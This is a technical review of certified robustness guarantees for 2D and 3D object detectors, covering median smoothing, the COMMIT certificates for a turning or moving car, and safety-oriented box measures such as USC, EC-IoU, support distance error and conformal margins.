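$$\text{certified recall}=\frac{\text{certifiably correct boxes}}{\text{labelled objects}}, \qquad \text{certified precision}=\frac{\text{certifiably correct boxes}}{\text{most boxes any perturbation can produce}}$$

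A box is certifiably correct if its class can't change and its worst-case IoU with the true box is above a threshold, which was 0.5 in the experiment.

Certifying precision requires an upper bound on the number of boxes because a perturbation can add false ones. Suppose three boxes are certifiably correct and a perturbation might fill two more slots. The certified precision is 3/5, since both extra boxes could be false. Using the number of boxes on the clean scan would give 3/3, but the false boxes could lower the actual precision below that.

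The paper says it counts "certifiably non-empty entries", but this would give the smallest possible number of boxes. The largest is the number of slots that can't be certified as empty.

Precision and recall both depend on the detector's score threshold. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as that threshold varies. For certified average precision, Chiang and colleagues use five thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8 and add up the area under the resulting steps, which gives a lower bound on the true area.

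### What the experiment found

The main experiment used the detector YOLOv3 on 5,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Each image had 2,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.25, and the certificates covered perturbations of up to ε = 0.36. Spread equally over every colour value in a 640 by 480 image, the largest of these perturbations would change each value by only about 0.1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

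With these settings, the bounds are roughly the 7th and 93rd percentiles. After allowing for sampling error, an object gets finite bounds only if it appears in the same slot in at least about 95% of the runs.

| Bins | Average precision | Certified, ordered by location | Certified, ordered by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.51% | 1.24% | 1.24% |
| Position | 28.90% | 2.67% | 3.23% |
| Class | 29.75% | 3.32% | 2.67% |
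| Both | 32.04% | 4.18% | 3.97% |

The second column shows results for smoothed detectors on clean images, with boxes ordered by location. The undefended detector had an average precision of 48.66%. Some of the drop from that score may be due to calculating the smoothed detectors' precision with only five thresholds, if the undefended detector's score comes from a finer curve.

The certified share of objects is higher than the certified average precision of 4.18%, which is low because it roughly multiplies certified precision by certified recall. In the best configuration, certified recall was 11.4% and certified precision was 29.7% at a score threshold of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.2, both were about 15%.

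The detailed results also show the problem of boxes shifting places in the list. When boxes were ordered by location without bins, lowering the score threshold from 0.8 to 0.1 raised ordinary recall from 19.8% to 27.0% but reduced certified recall from 6.8% to 3.8%, because the additional boxes pushed others into different slots. When boxes were ordered by score, the same change raised certified recall from 6.0% to 7.0%, presumably because low-scoring boxes join the end of the list and leave the rest in place.

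Larger perturbations reduce certified precision faster than certified recall. In a test on 500 images, raising ε from 0.10 to 0.50 halved recall, from 13.5% to 6.8%, and cut precision by three quarters, from 63.1% to 15.8%. These figures imply that the maximum number of boxes per labelled object doubled, from 0.21 to 0.43.

A more accurate detector isn't necessarily easier to certify. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN had slightly higher average precision than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but their certified scores were only 1.67% and 1.54%.

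The attack in the last section lowered the best smoothed detector's recall by only 1.1%, but the detector's certified recall at a score threshold of 0.8 is little more than half its ordinary recall of 20.9%. The slots probably account for some of this gap, because a false box that appears in 10% of the noisy runs can ruin every certificate in its bin but will rarely change a median.

### Slots for 3D boxes

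For a 3D detector, the natural bins are square cells on the ground, with separate slots for each class. These should separate objects better than image cells do, because two cars that line up in the camera's view can be 20 m apart on the road. The scheme below is a sketch of how this could work, not a published method.

The main difficulty is matching a car on the border between two cells. Suppose 46% of the noisy runs put its centre in the left cell, 44% put it in the right cell, and 10% miss the car. Each cell's slot is empty in more than half of the runs, so both medians are infinite. The smoothed detector therefore reports no car, although the base detector found it in 90% of the runs.

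If the split is 55% to 45%, with no misses, the car appears in the left cell, but its upper bound is infinite and it gets no certificate. The right cell can't be certified as empty either, which lowers certified precision. The reported box is also biased, because infinity fills the top 45% of the values in the left slot, so the median is about the 91st percentile of the detector's finite values. If the predicted lengths vary with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the reported box is about 13 cm too long.

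The bounds are finite for a perturbation of one noise standard deviation only if the car falls in the same cell in at least 84% of the runs. If the predicted centre varies by 10 cm along each axis, it must therefore be at least 10 cm from every border, before allowing for sampling error. With cells 10 m wide, about 4% of cars would be too close to a border.

A large cell can hold several cars, which then need an order. Ordering them by distance ahead works for a queue, but two cars driving side by side would keep swapping places in the order. Since the median of each number in a box is taken separately, the result could combine the position of one car with the size of the other. Cells 1.2 m wide would avoid this, because two cars 1.8 m wide can't both have their centres in one cell without overlapping. But about 31% of cars would then be too close to a border.

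One remedy is to add three more grids, shifted by half a cell along one axis, the other, or both. Every car is then at least a quarter of a cell (30 cm for the small cells) from all the borders in at least one of the four grids. All four can use the same noisy runs, so the detector needs no extra runs. But the planner would receive up to four copies of each car, and the certificate would also have to cover the step that merges them. The cells can't follow the detected cars instead, because a perturbation could then move the cells too.

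## What has been certified for 3D boxes so far?

COMMIT avoids the matching problem by certifying only one object, the vehicle ahead. It appears to be the only published method that certifies the boxes of full-size 3D detectors against every physical change in a stated range, such as every rotation of that vehicle by up to 30°. The final version, which Huang and colleagues published at AAAI in 2025, adds one detector to their preprint and leaves the main results for the other four unchanged. The preprint's appendices give results for more thresholds.

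### From small noise to a turning car

Median smoothing can only cover small changes to the input, and turning a car changes the input a lot. Suppose 1,000 laser points lie on the rear of our 4.5 m car, about 2.3 m from its centre. A 30° turn moves each point by 1.2 m, so the whole change has an ℓ2 norm of 38 m. For turns, Huang and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.25, presumably in metres for the point cloud, which makes this change about 150 standard deviations. With their 1,000 noisy runs and confidence level, the lemma can cover about 2.35 standard deviations.

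COMMIT therefore splits the range of angles into steps of 0.1°. Within one step, each of those points moves only 4 mm, and the norm is 13 cm, or half a standard deviation. For each step, the method does the following:

1. It puts the car at the angle where the step starts and records the camera image and the scan.
2. It runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of both and sorts the outputs.
3. It calculates how much the image and the scan can change within the step.
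4. It uses the median lemma to bound the smoothed output at every angle in the step.

The worst bound over all the steps then holds for the whole range. Write *m(z)* for the smoothed output when the car stands at angle *z*, and *q*<sub>p</sub>(α<sub>i</sub>) for the *p*-quantile of the noisy outputs at the start of step *i*. Let *r* combine the largest image change and the largest point-cloud change within any step, using the earlier formula for two sensors. Then for every angle in the range

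$$m(z) \;\ge\; \min_i\, q_{\Phi(-r)}(\alpha_i) $$

The highest Φ(*r*)-quantile gives an upper bound in the same way. COMMIT needs only the lower bound for the confidence score, but both bounds for each number that defines the box.

If only the point cloud changed in our example, *r* would be about 0.5, and the lower bound would be the 31st percentile. Allowing for sampling error, the bound is about the 250th lowest of the 1,000 scores. If that score is at least 0.8 in every step, the smoothed detector's score for the car is at least 0.8 at every angle.

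COMMIT allows different noise for the two sensors, but its experiments used the same noise levels for both: 0.25 for turns and 0.5 for displacements. The experiments could also have placed the car at the middle of each step, so that no angle in the step was more than 0.05° away. This would roughly halve *r* without extra runs.

Turning a car by up to 30° either way takes 600 steps, or 600,000 runs of the detector per scenario. The theorem also covers several kinds of motion at once, but the numbers of steps multiply, so combining these turns with 500 steps of displacement would take 300 million runs per scenario.

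### The experiment

All the scans and images come from CARLA, a driving simulator. Huang and colleagues trained the detectors on 3,500 frames, with Gaussian noise added for the smoothed versions. They built 62 scenarios for each kind of motion, with one car directly ahead. In the rotation tests, the car turns by up to 30° either way, which they say covers most lane changes. In the displacement tests, its distance ranges from 10 to 15 m, in steps of 1 cm.

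The 62 scenarios vary the car's colour and the presence of buildings and pedestrians, but they use only 15 places in one simulated town. Four of these places account for 40 of the scenarios, according to the preprint's list.

Of the five detectors, MonoCon uses only a camera, SECOND uses only LiDAR, and CLOCs, FocalsConv and MVX-Net use both. On the unperturbed inputs, every detector found the car with a score above 0.8 and an IoU above 0.5 in every scenario. This mostly shows that the simulated scenes are easy. MonoCon's average precision for cars is 100% on the simulated data but 19% on KITTI, a standard collection of real driving recordings.

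### Detection and IoU certificates go to different detectors

The table gives the share of scenarios in which COMMIT certified a score of at least 0.8 ("detection") and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box:

| Detector | Detection, up to 20° | IoU, up to 20° | Detection, up to 30° | IoU, up to 30° | Detection, 10–15 m | IoU, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 76% | 0% | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
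| SECOND | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | 50% | 69% | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | 100% | 0% | unclear | 0% | 85% | 0% |

For turns of up to 30°, Huang and colleagues report that FocalsConv had certified detection in all scenarios but a certified IoU of at least 0.5 in none of them. CLOCs had certified detection in 50% of scenarios and a certified IoU of at least 0.5 in 53.23%.

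A planner needs one detector that meets both conditions in the same scene, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. For CLOCs, 31 scenarios have a detection certificate and 33 have an IoU certificate, so between 2 and 31 of the 62 have both. No other detector has both certificates in any scenario for the full range of either motion.

FocalsConv assigns high confidence to cars whose boxes it places badly. For turns of up to 15°, an attack found an angle with an IoU below 0.5 in every scenario, even with smoothing, so no proof could have guaranteed an IoU of at least 0.5. A box that failed to turn with our car would still have an IoU of about 0.72 at 15°, so FocalsConv must also get the position or size wrong.

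SECOND has the opposite problem, with good boxes but low scores. Its detection share of 0% depends heavily on the threshold. In the preprint, Huang and colleagues also certify detection at a threshold of 0.5, where SECOND passes in every scenario for turns of up to 25°. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing for every detector, so comparing detectors at a single threshold partly measures how they scale their scores.

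SECOND's 100% for IoU is uncertain because another table in the preprint conflicts with it. That table covers 15 of the 62 scenarios, apparently with the same settings, and gives SECOND a certified share of 0% even for turns of up to 10°. If all 62 had passed, these 15 would have too, so either at least one table is wrong or the settings differed.

The entry for MVX-Net's detection at 30° is unclear because the printed value, 99.71%, is impossible. Any share of 62 scenarios is a multiple of about 1.6%. The attack also found failures in four scenarios, so the certified share can be at most 93.55%.

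The paper concludes that detectors with two sensors are more robust than those with one. The CLOCs results support this for displacement, and the detection results for FocalsConv and MVX-Net support it for turns. (The paper gives the gain over the best single-sensor detector as 25.19 points, but the difference between 100% and 75.81% is 24.19.) But FocalsConv has no certificate at all over the full range of distances, while the camera-only MonoCon has a detection certificate in 27% of scenarios. How a detector combines its sensors seems to matter at least as much as how many it has, as Huang and colleagues also note.

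### Where the bounds are loose

Huang and colleagues measure how tight the certificates are by comparing them with attacks. Each attack tries 6,000 angles spaced 0.01° apart, or 5,000 distances spaced 1 mm apart, and keeps the worst result. If the attack finds no failure in a scenario that has no certificate, the detector's robustness there remains unknown.

For detection under rotation, the share of scenarios certified is almost the same as the share that survived the attack. With rotations of up to 30°, the two shares were equal for CLOCs (50%) and FocalsConv (100%). MonoCon survived the attack in 81% of scenarios, and COMMIT certified 76%.

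The IoU results are much looser. MVX-Net kept an IoU above 0.5 in every scenario under every rotation attack, yet COMMIT certified none of them. For CLOCs, the preprint shows how the difference grows with the threshold:

| IoU threshold | Survived turns of up to 30° | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 0% |

The theorem that turns coordinate intervals into a minimum IoU could explain much of this, since in the earlier example it guaranteed only 0.52 when the true minimum was 0.76. The intervals may also be wide, because noise with σ = 0.25 m typically moves each point by more than 40 cm. The paper doesn't report the intervals, so we can't tell how much each cause contributes.

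Shorter steps don't seem to help much with rotation. In a test on 15 scenarios, Huang and colleagues made the steps up to three times shorter, and the certified shares hardly changed.

Even the detection certificates can be loose for displacement. At distances of 10 to 12 m, FocalsConv withstood the attack in 97% of scenarios, but COMMIT certified only 5%. The median lemma must cover every change of a given size to the image and the scan, including many that no moving car would produce. Shorter steps might help more with displacement.

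Adding more noise can also raise or lower the share of detections certified, depending on the detector. For turns of up to 30°, doubling σ to 0.5 raised CLOCs's share from 50% to 79% but lowered MonoCon's from 76% to 31%. Smoothing can also make a detector worse. For turns of up to 20°, the base version of CLOCs kept its score above 0.8 under attack in every scenario, while the smoothed version did so in only half.

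### Does the 95% confidence level cover the whole box?

Huang and colleagues set the overall confidence at 95%. For a range of 600 steps, the pseudocode in the preprint therefore divides the allowed failure probability of 0.05 by 600. This is enough for the detection certificate, which needs one lower bound per step.

The IoU certificate needs 14 bounds per step, but the pseudocode gives each of them the full failure probability of 0.05/600. The failure probabilities could add up to 14 × 0.05, or 0.7, so the calculation guarantees only 30% confidence. The true confidence is probably much higher, because all the bounds use the same runs and many of them will fail together or not matter.

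Correcting this by dividing the failure probability by a further 14 would only reduce the largest change that 1,000 runs can cover from 2.35 to 2.26 standard deviations.

Even when the 95% confidence level is correct, it applies to each scenario separately. If COMMIT certifies all 62 scenarios, up to about three of those certificates could be wrong on average.

### How far apart are two scans?

COMMIT measures the change in the input between the two ends of a step. Its certificate also relies on the assumption that no two angles within the step give inputs that are farther apart. Without this assumption, the image could change a lot halfway through a step and then change back.

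Huang and colleagues say this is hard to prove, so they checked it on random pairs of camera images from six places. For displacement, the intervals they checked were 7 cm long, which is longer than the certificate's 1 cm steps. For rotation, the intervals were 0.06° wide, which is narrower than the certificate's 0.1° steps. They show no such check for point clouds.

For a fixed set of points that turns with the car, a proof is easy. If point *i* is at a horizontal distance ρ<sub>i</sub> from the axis, a turn by an angle Δ changes the cloud by

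$$2\sin\!\Big(\frac{\Delta}{2}\Big)\sqrt{\sum_i \rho_i^2}$$

This grows with Δ up to 180°, so the two ends of a step are always the farthest apart.

However, real LiDAR points don't turn with the car. The laser beams keep their directions and hit different spots on the car after it turns. The number of points can also change, and then the ℓ2 distance between the two scans isn't defined. The theorem describes every scan as a list of *N* points, but the paper doesn't explain how to pair the points of two scans or what to do when one scan has more points than the other.

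If we pair the points by laser beam and compare the distances each beam measures, the comparison fails at the edges of the car. When our car turns by 0.1°, the edge of its outline seen from behind can move sideways by about 4 mm. If neighbouring beams are 4 cm apart at the car, the edge crosses a beam in about one step out of ten, in each row of beams. The distance this beam measures might then jump from 12 m to 30 m, which is 72 standard deviations of the noise. One such jump would prevent a certificate for the whole range.

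COMMIT did produce certificates, so its code must measure the distance in some other way. If it rotates a fixed set of points with the car, the mathematics works, but the guarantee covers only rotated copies of one scan, not the scans a sensor would record of a car at those angles. Camera images don't have this problem, because they always have the same number of pixels in the same order.

### What the tests leave out

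COMMIT has no results on real scans, which differ from simulated ones in ways that affect robustness. Chandorkar and colleagues found that the sparser scans of nuScenes made detectors more vulnerable to deleted points. A certificate for one sensor may therefore be little evidence of robustness with another.

COMMIT's certificates don't cover added or deleted points either, and a detector that resists shifted points won't necessarily resist added or deleted ones. PointPillars resisted shifts much better than added points, which Chandorkar and colleagues attribute to its coarse grid.

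The displacement tests stop at 15 m because all the detectors became much worse at that distance. At 50 km/h, a car covers 15 m in about one second.

Huang and colleagues call the extension to several objects straightforward and suggest using the fixed slots of Chiang and colleagues. Those slots gave a certified average precision of only about 4% in images, so the extension would probably lose most of the certificates.

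A car also couldn't compute such a certificate while driving, because the computation requires the true box and the data its sensors would record if the vehicle ahead were at each of 600 other angles.

### Other guarantees for 3D boxes

No later work seems to have certified 3D boxes against every change in a stated set. *LipSSD*, from July 2026, still describes certified defences for object detection as "at an early stage". Recent work mostly tests 3D detectors by attacking them. For example, *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) is a test suite that shifts, removes and adds points to make a detector fail.

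Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, presents an earlier method that certifies a tolerance on each number of the box instead of an IoU. The method adapts PIXOR, a LiDAR detector that predicts the footprints of cars seen from above. During training, it computes bounds on the score and box numbers when the values a few layers before the network's output change by up to a small amount ξ. The training loss for a car reaches zero only if the score stays above its threshold and every number stays within its tolerance of the true value.

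If the loss is zero for a training scan, the guarantee holds for every other scan that changes those inner values by at most ξ. The proof is deterministic, but its perturbation set is hard to interpret because nobody knows how far a laser point can move before an inner value changes by more than ξ. In a small KITTI test with ξ = 0.001, Cheng found that some ordinary models already had zero loss at a tolerance of 0.01, but didn't report on how many scans.

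The method also replaces NMS, which could delete the box that has the guarantee. It enlarges the highest-scoring box until it contains all the candidates that strongly overlap it. On KITTI, this could combine 20 boxes and make the result 60% wider and 30% longer. If the original box matched the car exactly, the enlarged box would have an IoU of only 1/(1.6 × 1.3), or 0.48, with the car. It would contain the whole car but fall below COMMIT's IoU threshold.

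In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) also enlarge boxes, but they give a statistical guarantee about new scenes. Their walking robot has to avoid furniture in rooms it hasn't seen before. They take a few hundred rooms with known obstacles and measure how much they must enlarge the detector's 3D boxes in each room to cover every obstacle from every viewpoint. They choose a margin that was enough in nearly all of these rooms. With high confidence, the probability that this margin is too small in a new room of the same kind is at most ε, which the user chooses.

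The guarantee uses the worst viewpoint in each room because the robot's planner chooses its route, and larger boxes change that route. In 100 simulated test rooms, the share of rooms with a missed obstacle stayed below ε. With a margin based on the average over viewpoints, that share exceeded ε at every setting tested. Dixit and colleagues check a fixed sample of viewpoints because they can't check all of them.

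Unlike COMMIT's certificates, this guarantee can cover rooms without labels. But it assumes that new rooms resemble the old ones, so it doesn't protect against someone who tampers with the sensor.

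## Which errors in a box matter to the vehicle?

Cheng's method and that of Dixit and colleagues both enlarge boxes, because a box that is too big is usually safer than one that is too small. IoU doesn't reflect this difference in safety. Suppose our 4.5 m car has its rear bumper 20 m straight ahead. If the detector places the box 0.5 m too near or 0.5 m too far, the IoU is 4.0/5.0, or 0.80, either way. With the nearer box, the planner calculates 19.5 m of free road and brakes slightly early. With the farther box, it calculates 20.5 m, and if it tries to stop 40 cm behind the box, the vehicle hits the car.

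### One-sided specifications

The strictest one-sided specification requires the perturbed box *b′* to cover the whole true box *t*:

$$t \subseteq b'$$

A weaker one concerns only the faces nearest the vehicle. Let *r*<sub>b</sub>(*u*) be the distance at which a ray from the vehicle in direction *u* first meets box *b*, or infinity if it misses. The specification is then

$$r_{b'}(u) \le r_t(u) \quad \text{for every direction } u$$

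The detector must never report free space where there is a car. The box that is 0.5 m too near meets this condition but leaves the front half-metre of the car uncovered. This is harmless while the vehicle stays behind the car, but not if the vehicle overtakes and pulls back in.

*USC* ("uncompromising spatial constraints"; Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) expresses nearly the same requirement in two 2D views. In the view from the vehicle, the outline of the predicted box must enclose the outline of the true one. A huge box far behind the car could satisfy this, so *USC* adds a condition on the view from above. The nearest point of the predicted box must be no farther from the vehicle than that of the true box, and the near sides of the two boxes must not cross.

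To grade boxes that fail, they multiply two scores. One is the share of the true outline that the predicted outline covers. The other compares distances to three points on each box: the nearest point *c* and the leftmost and rightmost visible corners, *l* and *r*. If *t*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> are the distances to these points, the combined score is

$$\mathrm{USC} = \frac{\mathrm{area}(b\cap t)}{\mathrm{area}(t)} \times \left(\prod_{i\in\{c,l,r\}}\frac{t_i}{\max(b_i,t_i)}\right)^{1/3}$$

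where the areas are those of the outlines seen from the vehicle. For a sensor level with the middle of our car, the box that is 0.5 m too near scores 1 and the box that is 0.5 m too far scores 0.93. If the rear bumper is only 5 m away, the same error lowers the score to 0.75.

Liao and colleagues compared detectors' scores with the vehicle's collision rate in a simulation with automatic emergency braking. Ignoring sign, the correlation with collision rate was 0.70 for average precision, 0.81 for the nuScenes score, 0.81 for the USC score, and 0.93 for the average of the nuScenes and USC scores. Near-side coverage alone therefore predicted crashes about as well as the general-purpose nuScenes score, but it seems to add information that the nuScenes score lacks.

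### Weighting the near side

The USC score stays at 1 once a box covers the near side, so it can't rank the boxes that pass. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, therefore propose an "ego-centric" IoU, which gives more weight to the parts of the car nearest the vehicle. A point *p* of the true footprint has the weight

$$\omega(p)=\left(\frac{\text{distance to the centre of } t}{\text{distance to } p}\right)^{\alpha}$$

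and the measure is

$$\mathrm{EC\text{-}IoU}(b,t)=\frac{\mathrm{area}_\omega(b\cap t)}{\mathrm{area}_\omega(t)+\mathrm{area}(b\setminus t)}$$

where area<sub>ω</sub> is the weighted area. With α = 0 this is ordinary IoU. With α = 2 and the centre of our car 10 m ahead, the box that is 0.5 m too near scores 0.84 and the one that is 0.5 m too far scores 0.76. At 40 m the scores are 0.81 and 0.79, so the measure hardly distinguishes them.

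A minimum EC-IoU requirement is stricter about boxes that are too far away than about boxes that are too near, but it still accepts some that are too far. At 10 m, a threshold of 0.7 accepts a box up to 1.0 m too near or 0.63 m too far. Ordinary IoU with the same threshold allows 0.79 m in either direction.

EC-IoU reveals errors that IoU hides. On nuScenes, CenterPoint's average for trucks fell from 0.75 under IoU to 0.67 under EC-IoU, while its average for cars fell only from 0.76 to 0.74. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking case, in which a LiDAR detector also received data from roadside sensors. The added data raised its average precision from 57.0% to 67.5% with boxes matched by IoU, but only from 55.1% to 55.8% with boxes matched by EC-IoU, apparently because the roadside data tended to push boxes slightly away from the vehicle.

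When EC-IoU was added to the training of SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans a path, the collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. Ordinary IoU, tracking accuracy and the nuScenes score all got slightly worse. The test used recorded drives, in which other road users can't react to the planned path, so it is weaker evidence than a simulation in which they can.

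### Support distance error

Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, measure near-side errors in metres. They draw one line through the vehicle along its heading and another across it. An object's distance from the lengthwise line shows how much room there is to pass, and its distance from the crosswise line shows how much road is free ahead. The support distance error (SDE) for a line *ℓ* is

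$$\mathrm{SDE}_\ell=\min_{p\in t} d(p,\ell)-\min_{p\in b} d(p,\ell)$$

A positive error means the box sticks out towards the line, and a negative error means it leaves part of the object uncovered. The box that is 0.5 m too far has an error of −0.5 m along the road. The usual summary takes the larger of the two absolute values, which discards the sign, so a one-sided specification has to use the signed errors. For example, it could require both to be at least −0.1 m.

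Deng and colleagues tested SDE on cases in Waymo's data where an object entered a box 80% larger than the self-driving car. They call these events collisions, though most were presumably close passes. The detector's boxes had an average IoU of 0.903 when it was right about the event and 0.904 when it missed an event or reported a false one, so IoU did not show which boxes would mislead the vehicle. The average SDE was 11 cm in the correct cases and 16 cm in the others.

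The choice of measure also changed the ranking of detectors. Under average precision based on IoU, PointPillars scored 0.720 and a more complex detector, PV-RCNN, scored 0.797. With SDE and extra weight on nearby objects, PointPillars was slightly ahead, at 0.817 to 0.808.

Even a perfect box has some support distance error, because cars have rounded corners. Within 5 m of the vehicle, the dataset's true boxes had an average error of 6 cm and PV-RCNN's boxes 11 cm. A specification that required errors below 5 cm would therefore reject many correct boxes.

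### Building an envelope from coordinate intervals

A box of exactly the right size covers the whole car only if it is also in exactly the right place, because a shift of even 1 cm exposes one side. The detector can fix this by reporting an envelope, a larger box that contains every box allowed by the coordinate intervals, which can come from median smoothing, for instance. The construction below is derived here, not taken from a published method.

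Suppose the intervals allow the centre of our car to be off by δ along each axis and the heading by η either way, and the largest allowed length and width are *l* and *w*. For small heading errors, the envelope's length and width are

$$L = 2\delta + l\cos\eta + w\sin\eta, \qquad W = 2\delta + l\sin\eta + w\cos\eta$$

With δ = 10 cm, η = 2° and an exact size of 4.5 by 1.8 m, the envelope measures 4.76 by 2.16 m. It extends 13 cm beyond each end of the car and 18 cm beyond each side. COMMIT's theorem uses the same shape to bound the IoU, and here the shape itself is the output.

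On the road, the vehicle has only the scan it received, which an attacker may already have changed. Undoing a perturbation takes a change of the same size, so if the attacker stayed within the budget, the clean scan is also within that budget of the received one. The intervals and the envelope computed from the received scan therefore contain the smoothed box for the clean scan. The vehicle needs no labels to compute them, but it still needs the many noisy runs.

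The envelope is certain to cover the clean box, but it may not cover the car. If the car sticks out of the clean box by up to 15 cm, the envelope needs another 15 cm on every side, which makes it 5.06 by 2.46 m. The certificate can't provide that margin because it doesn't bound the detector's ordinary errors.

A vehicle that needs only the free distance ahead can use a simpler version, which needs one bound instead of the 14 for a full box. It calculates the distance to the box's near face in every noisy run and smooths that distance. For a perturbation of one noise standard deviation, it reports the 124th smallest of 1,000 distances. With 99.9% confidence, this is no more than the distance that the smoothed detector would give on the clean scan.

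### Why the box needs a size limit

A box 100 m long and 100 m wide covers every car near the vehicle and has a perfect USC score, but a planner that received it could only stop. Deng and colleagues point out that a box that sticks out too far can also be dangerous, because the vehicle may brake suddenly and be hit from behind.

A minimum IoU would limit the size. If *b′* covers *t*, their IoU is vol(*t*)/vol(*b′*), so a minimum of 0.5 allows at most twice the car's volume. But all the extra volume could be at one end, so a box 9 m long, with the right width and height, could stick out 4.5 m towards the vehicle and still meet the minimum. A separate limit for each face is more useful. The limit on the sides matters most for a car in the next lane, because a wide envelope can block the vehicle's own lane. If the car's heading were completely unknown, the envelope would be 5.05 m wide, which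 is wider than a typical lane of about 3.5 m.

The size limit must hold on every perturbed scan, and the envelope changes from scan to scan. A perturbed scan can be up to ε away from the clean one, and its own intervals cover perturbations of up to another ε. Checking the limit from the clean scan therefore requires intervals for perturbations of up to 2ε. If these are twice as wide as the intervals for ε, every possible envelope fits inside a box of 5.01 by 2.51 m. Our car would then pass a limit of 40 cm per side but fail one of 30 cm.

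### Enlarging boxes by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction chooses a margin from past errors instead of from a perturbation set. It is the method behind the walking robot of Dixit and colleagues. In the basic version, they would sort the margins that *N* calibration rooms needed and use the one at position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$$

If the new room is drawn in the same way as the others, its margin is equally likely to have any rank among them, so the chosen margin is large enough with probability at least 1 − ε. With 400 rooms and ε = 0.15, the chosen margin is the 341st smallest. Dixit and colleagues choose a somewhat larger margin, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular rooms they collected.

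The margin for 85% of rooms was 73 cm on every side, which turns a chair 50 cm wide into an obstacle almost 2 m wide. The robot could still move around because it treated space as occupied only if its boxes had covered that space from every viewpoint so far, so the obstacles soon shrank. In 30 real arrangements of chairs, it stayed safe in 90% of trials. With a margin of 2 cm, calibrated on average errors instead of the worst viewpoint, it hit a chair in half of the trials. The shrinking step assumes that nothing moves, so it wouldn't work in traffic.

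Other recent work on robot navigation gives similar guarantees for ellipsoids and map cells. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) enlarges ellipsoids until each contains an obstacle's true point cloud with a chosen probability. *KEPT* (2026) gives a guarantee for map cells and notes that this doesn't amount to the guarantee Dixit and colleagues provide for a robot's whole run.

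A conformal guarantee is an average over scenes. An 85% guarantee allows the margin to be too small in 15 scenes out of 100, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The average can also hide poor coverage of one class, as *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out. If 90% of objects are cars and 10% are pedestrians, a margin that covers every car but only half of the pedestrians still has 95% coverage overall. A perturbation certificate applies to one scene and holds for every change in the specified set, including the one an attacker would choose.

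Conformal prediction also requires new scenes to resemble the calibration scenes, and *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that real deployments rarely satisfy this. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that some conformal methods cover only the objects that the detector found, and that enlarging boxes doesn't help when the detector returns no boxes for an image.

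Conformal prediction can supply the margin that the envelope lacks. Suppose that in 95% of new clean scenes, no part of any car sticks out of its smoothed box by more than *q*. If the vehicle adds *q* to every side of the envelope, the enlarged envelope covers every car in those scenes under every perturbation in the set, apart from sampling errors in the smoothing. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) mentions conformal methods that account for adversarial perturbations directly.

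### Proofs that enclose the true pose

A proof can enclose an object's true position without relying on a detector's clean output if the object's exact shape is known. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) does this for a camera that sees a known target, such as a runway marking. The method divides all possible camera positions and angles into small regions and computes every pixel the target could occupy for each region. It discards a region if the real image shows the target outside those pixels, and it uses the target's corners to narrow down the rest. The remaining regions must contain the camera's true position and angle.

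The remaining set contained the true pose in all 100 simulated landings and all 138 real images of a road sign. For the sign, after basic noise removal, the set had on average 1.2% of the volume of the starting range. Because a pose has six numbers, even a volume this small can leave each number imprecise. If all six ranges shrank equally, each would still be about 48% of its original width.

Ladner and colleagues prefer sets with a smaller volume because returning the whole starting range would always be correct. An envelope needs a size limit for the same reason. Their proof assumes that the target is clearly visible and that noise never erases its edges. A detector on the road would also have to handle thousands of car models whose shapes it doesn't know exactly.

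### The case for general-purpose specifications

A one-sided specification depends on where the vehicle is and where it is going. The part of a parked car nearest the vehicle is its rear when the vehicle approaches from behind and its side when the vehicle pulls out of a driveway, so a certificate for one route may not apply to another. IoU and tolerances relative to the detected car's own axes stay the same wherever the vehicle is, so two companies with different planners can use the same certificate. Deng and colleagues similarly object that judging detectors by their effect on a planner can give inconsistent results when the planning algorithm or its training differs.

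General-purpose measures such as IoU also make detectors easier to compare. A detector can raise its USC score just by enlarging all its boxes, but this would lower its IoU.

The most serious objection to near-side rules is that they ignore errors that matter for predicting motion. Every one-sided specification above, like a minimum IoU, accepts a box that faces backwards, which may lead the planner to predict that the car will drive the wrong way. Deng and colleagues define a version of SDE for future moments, but it moves the predicted box along the object's true path, so it doesn't measure errors in predicting that path.

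Even a box that is too near can be dangerous when the planner compares two scans. Suppose the box is 0.5 m too near in one scan and correct in the next, a tenth of a second later. Neither box overstates the free road, but the car ahead seems to be pulling away 5 m/s faster than it is. Limiting this error requires a bound on the position error in both directions.
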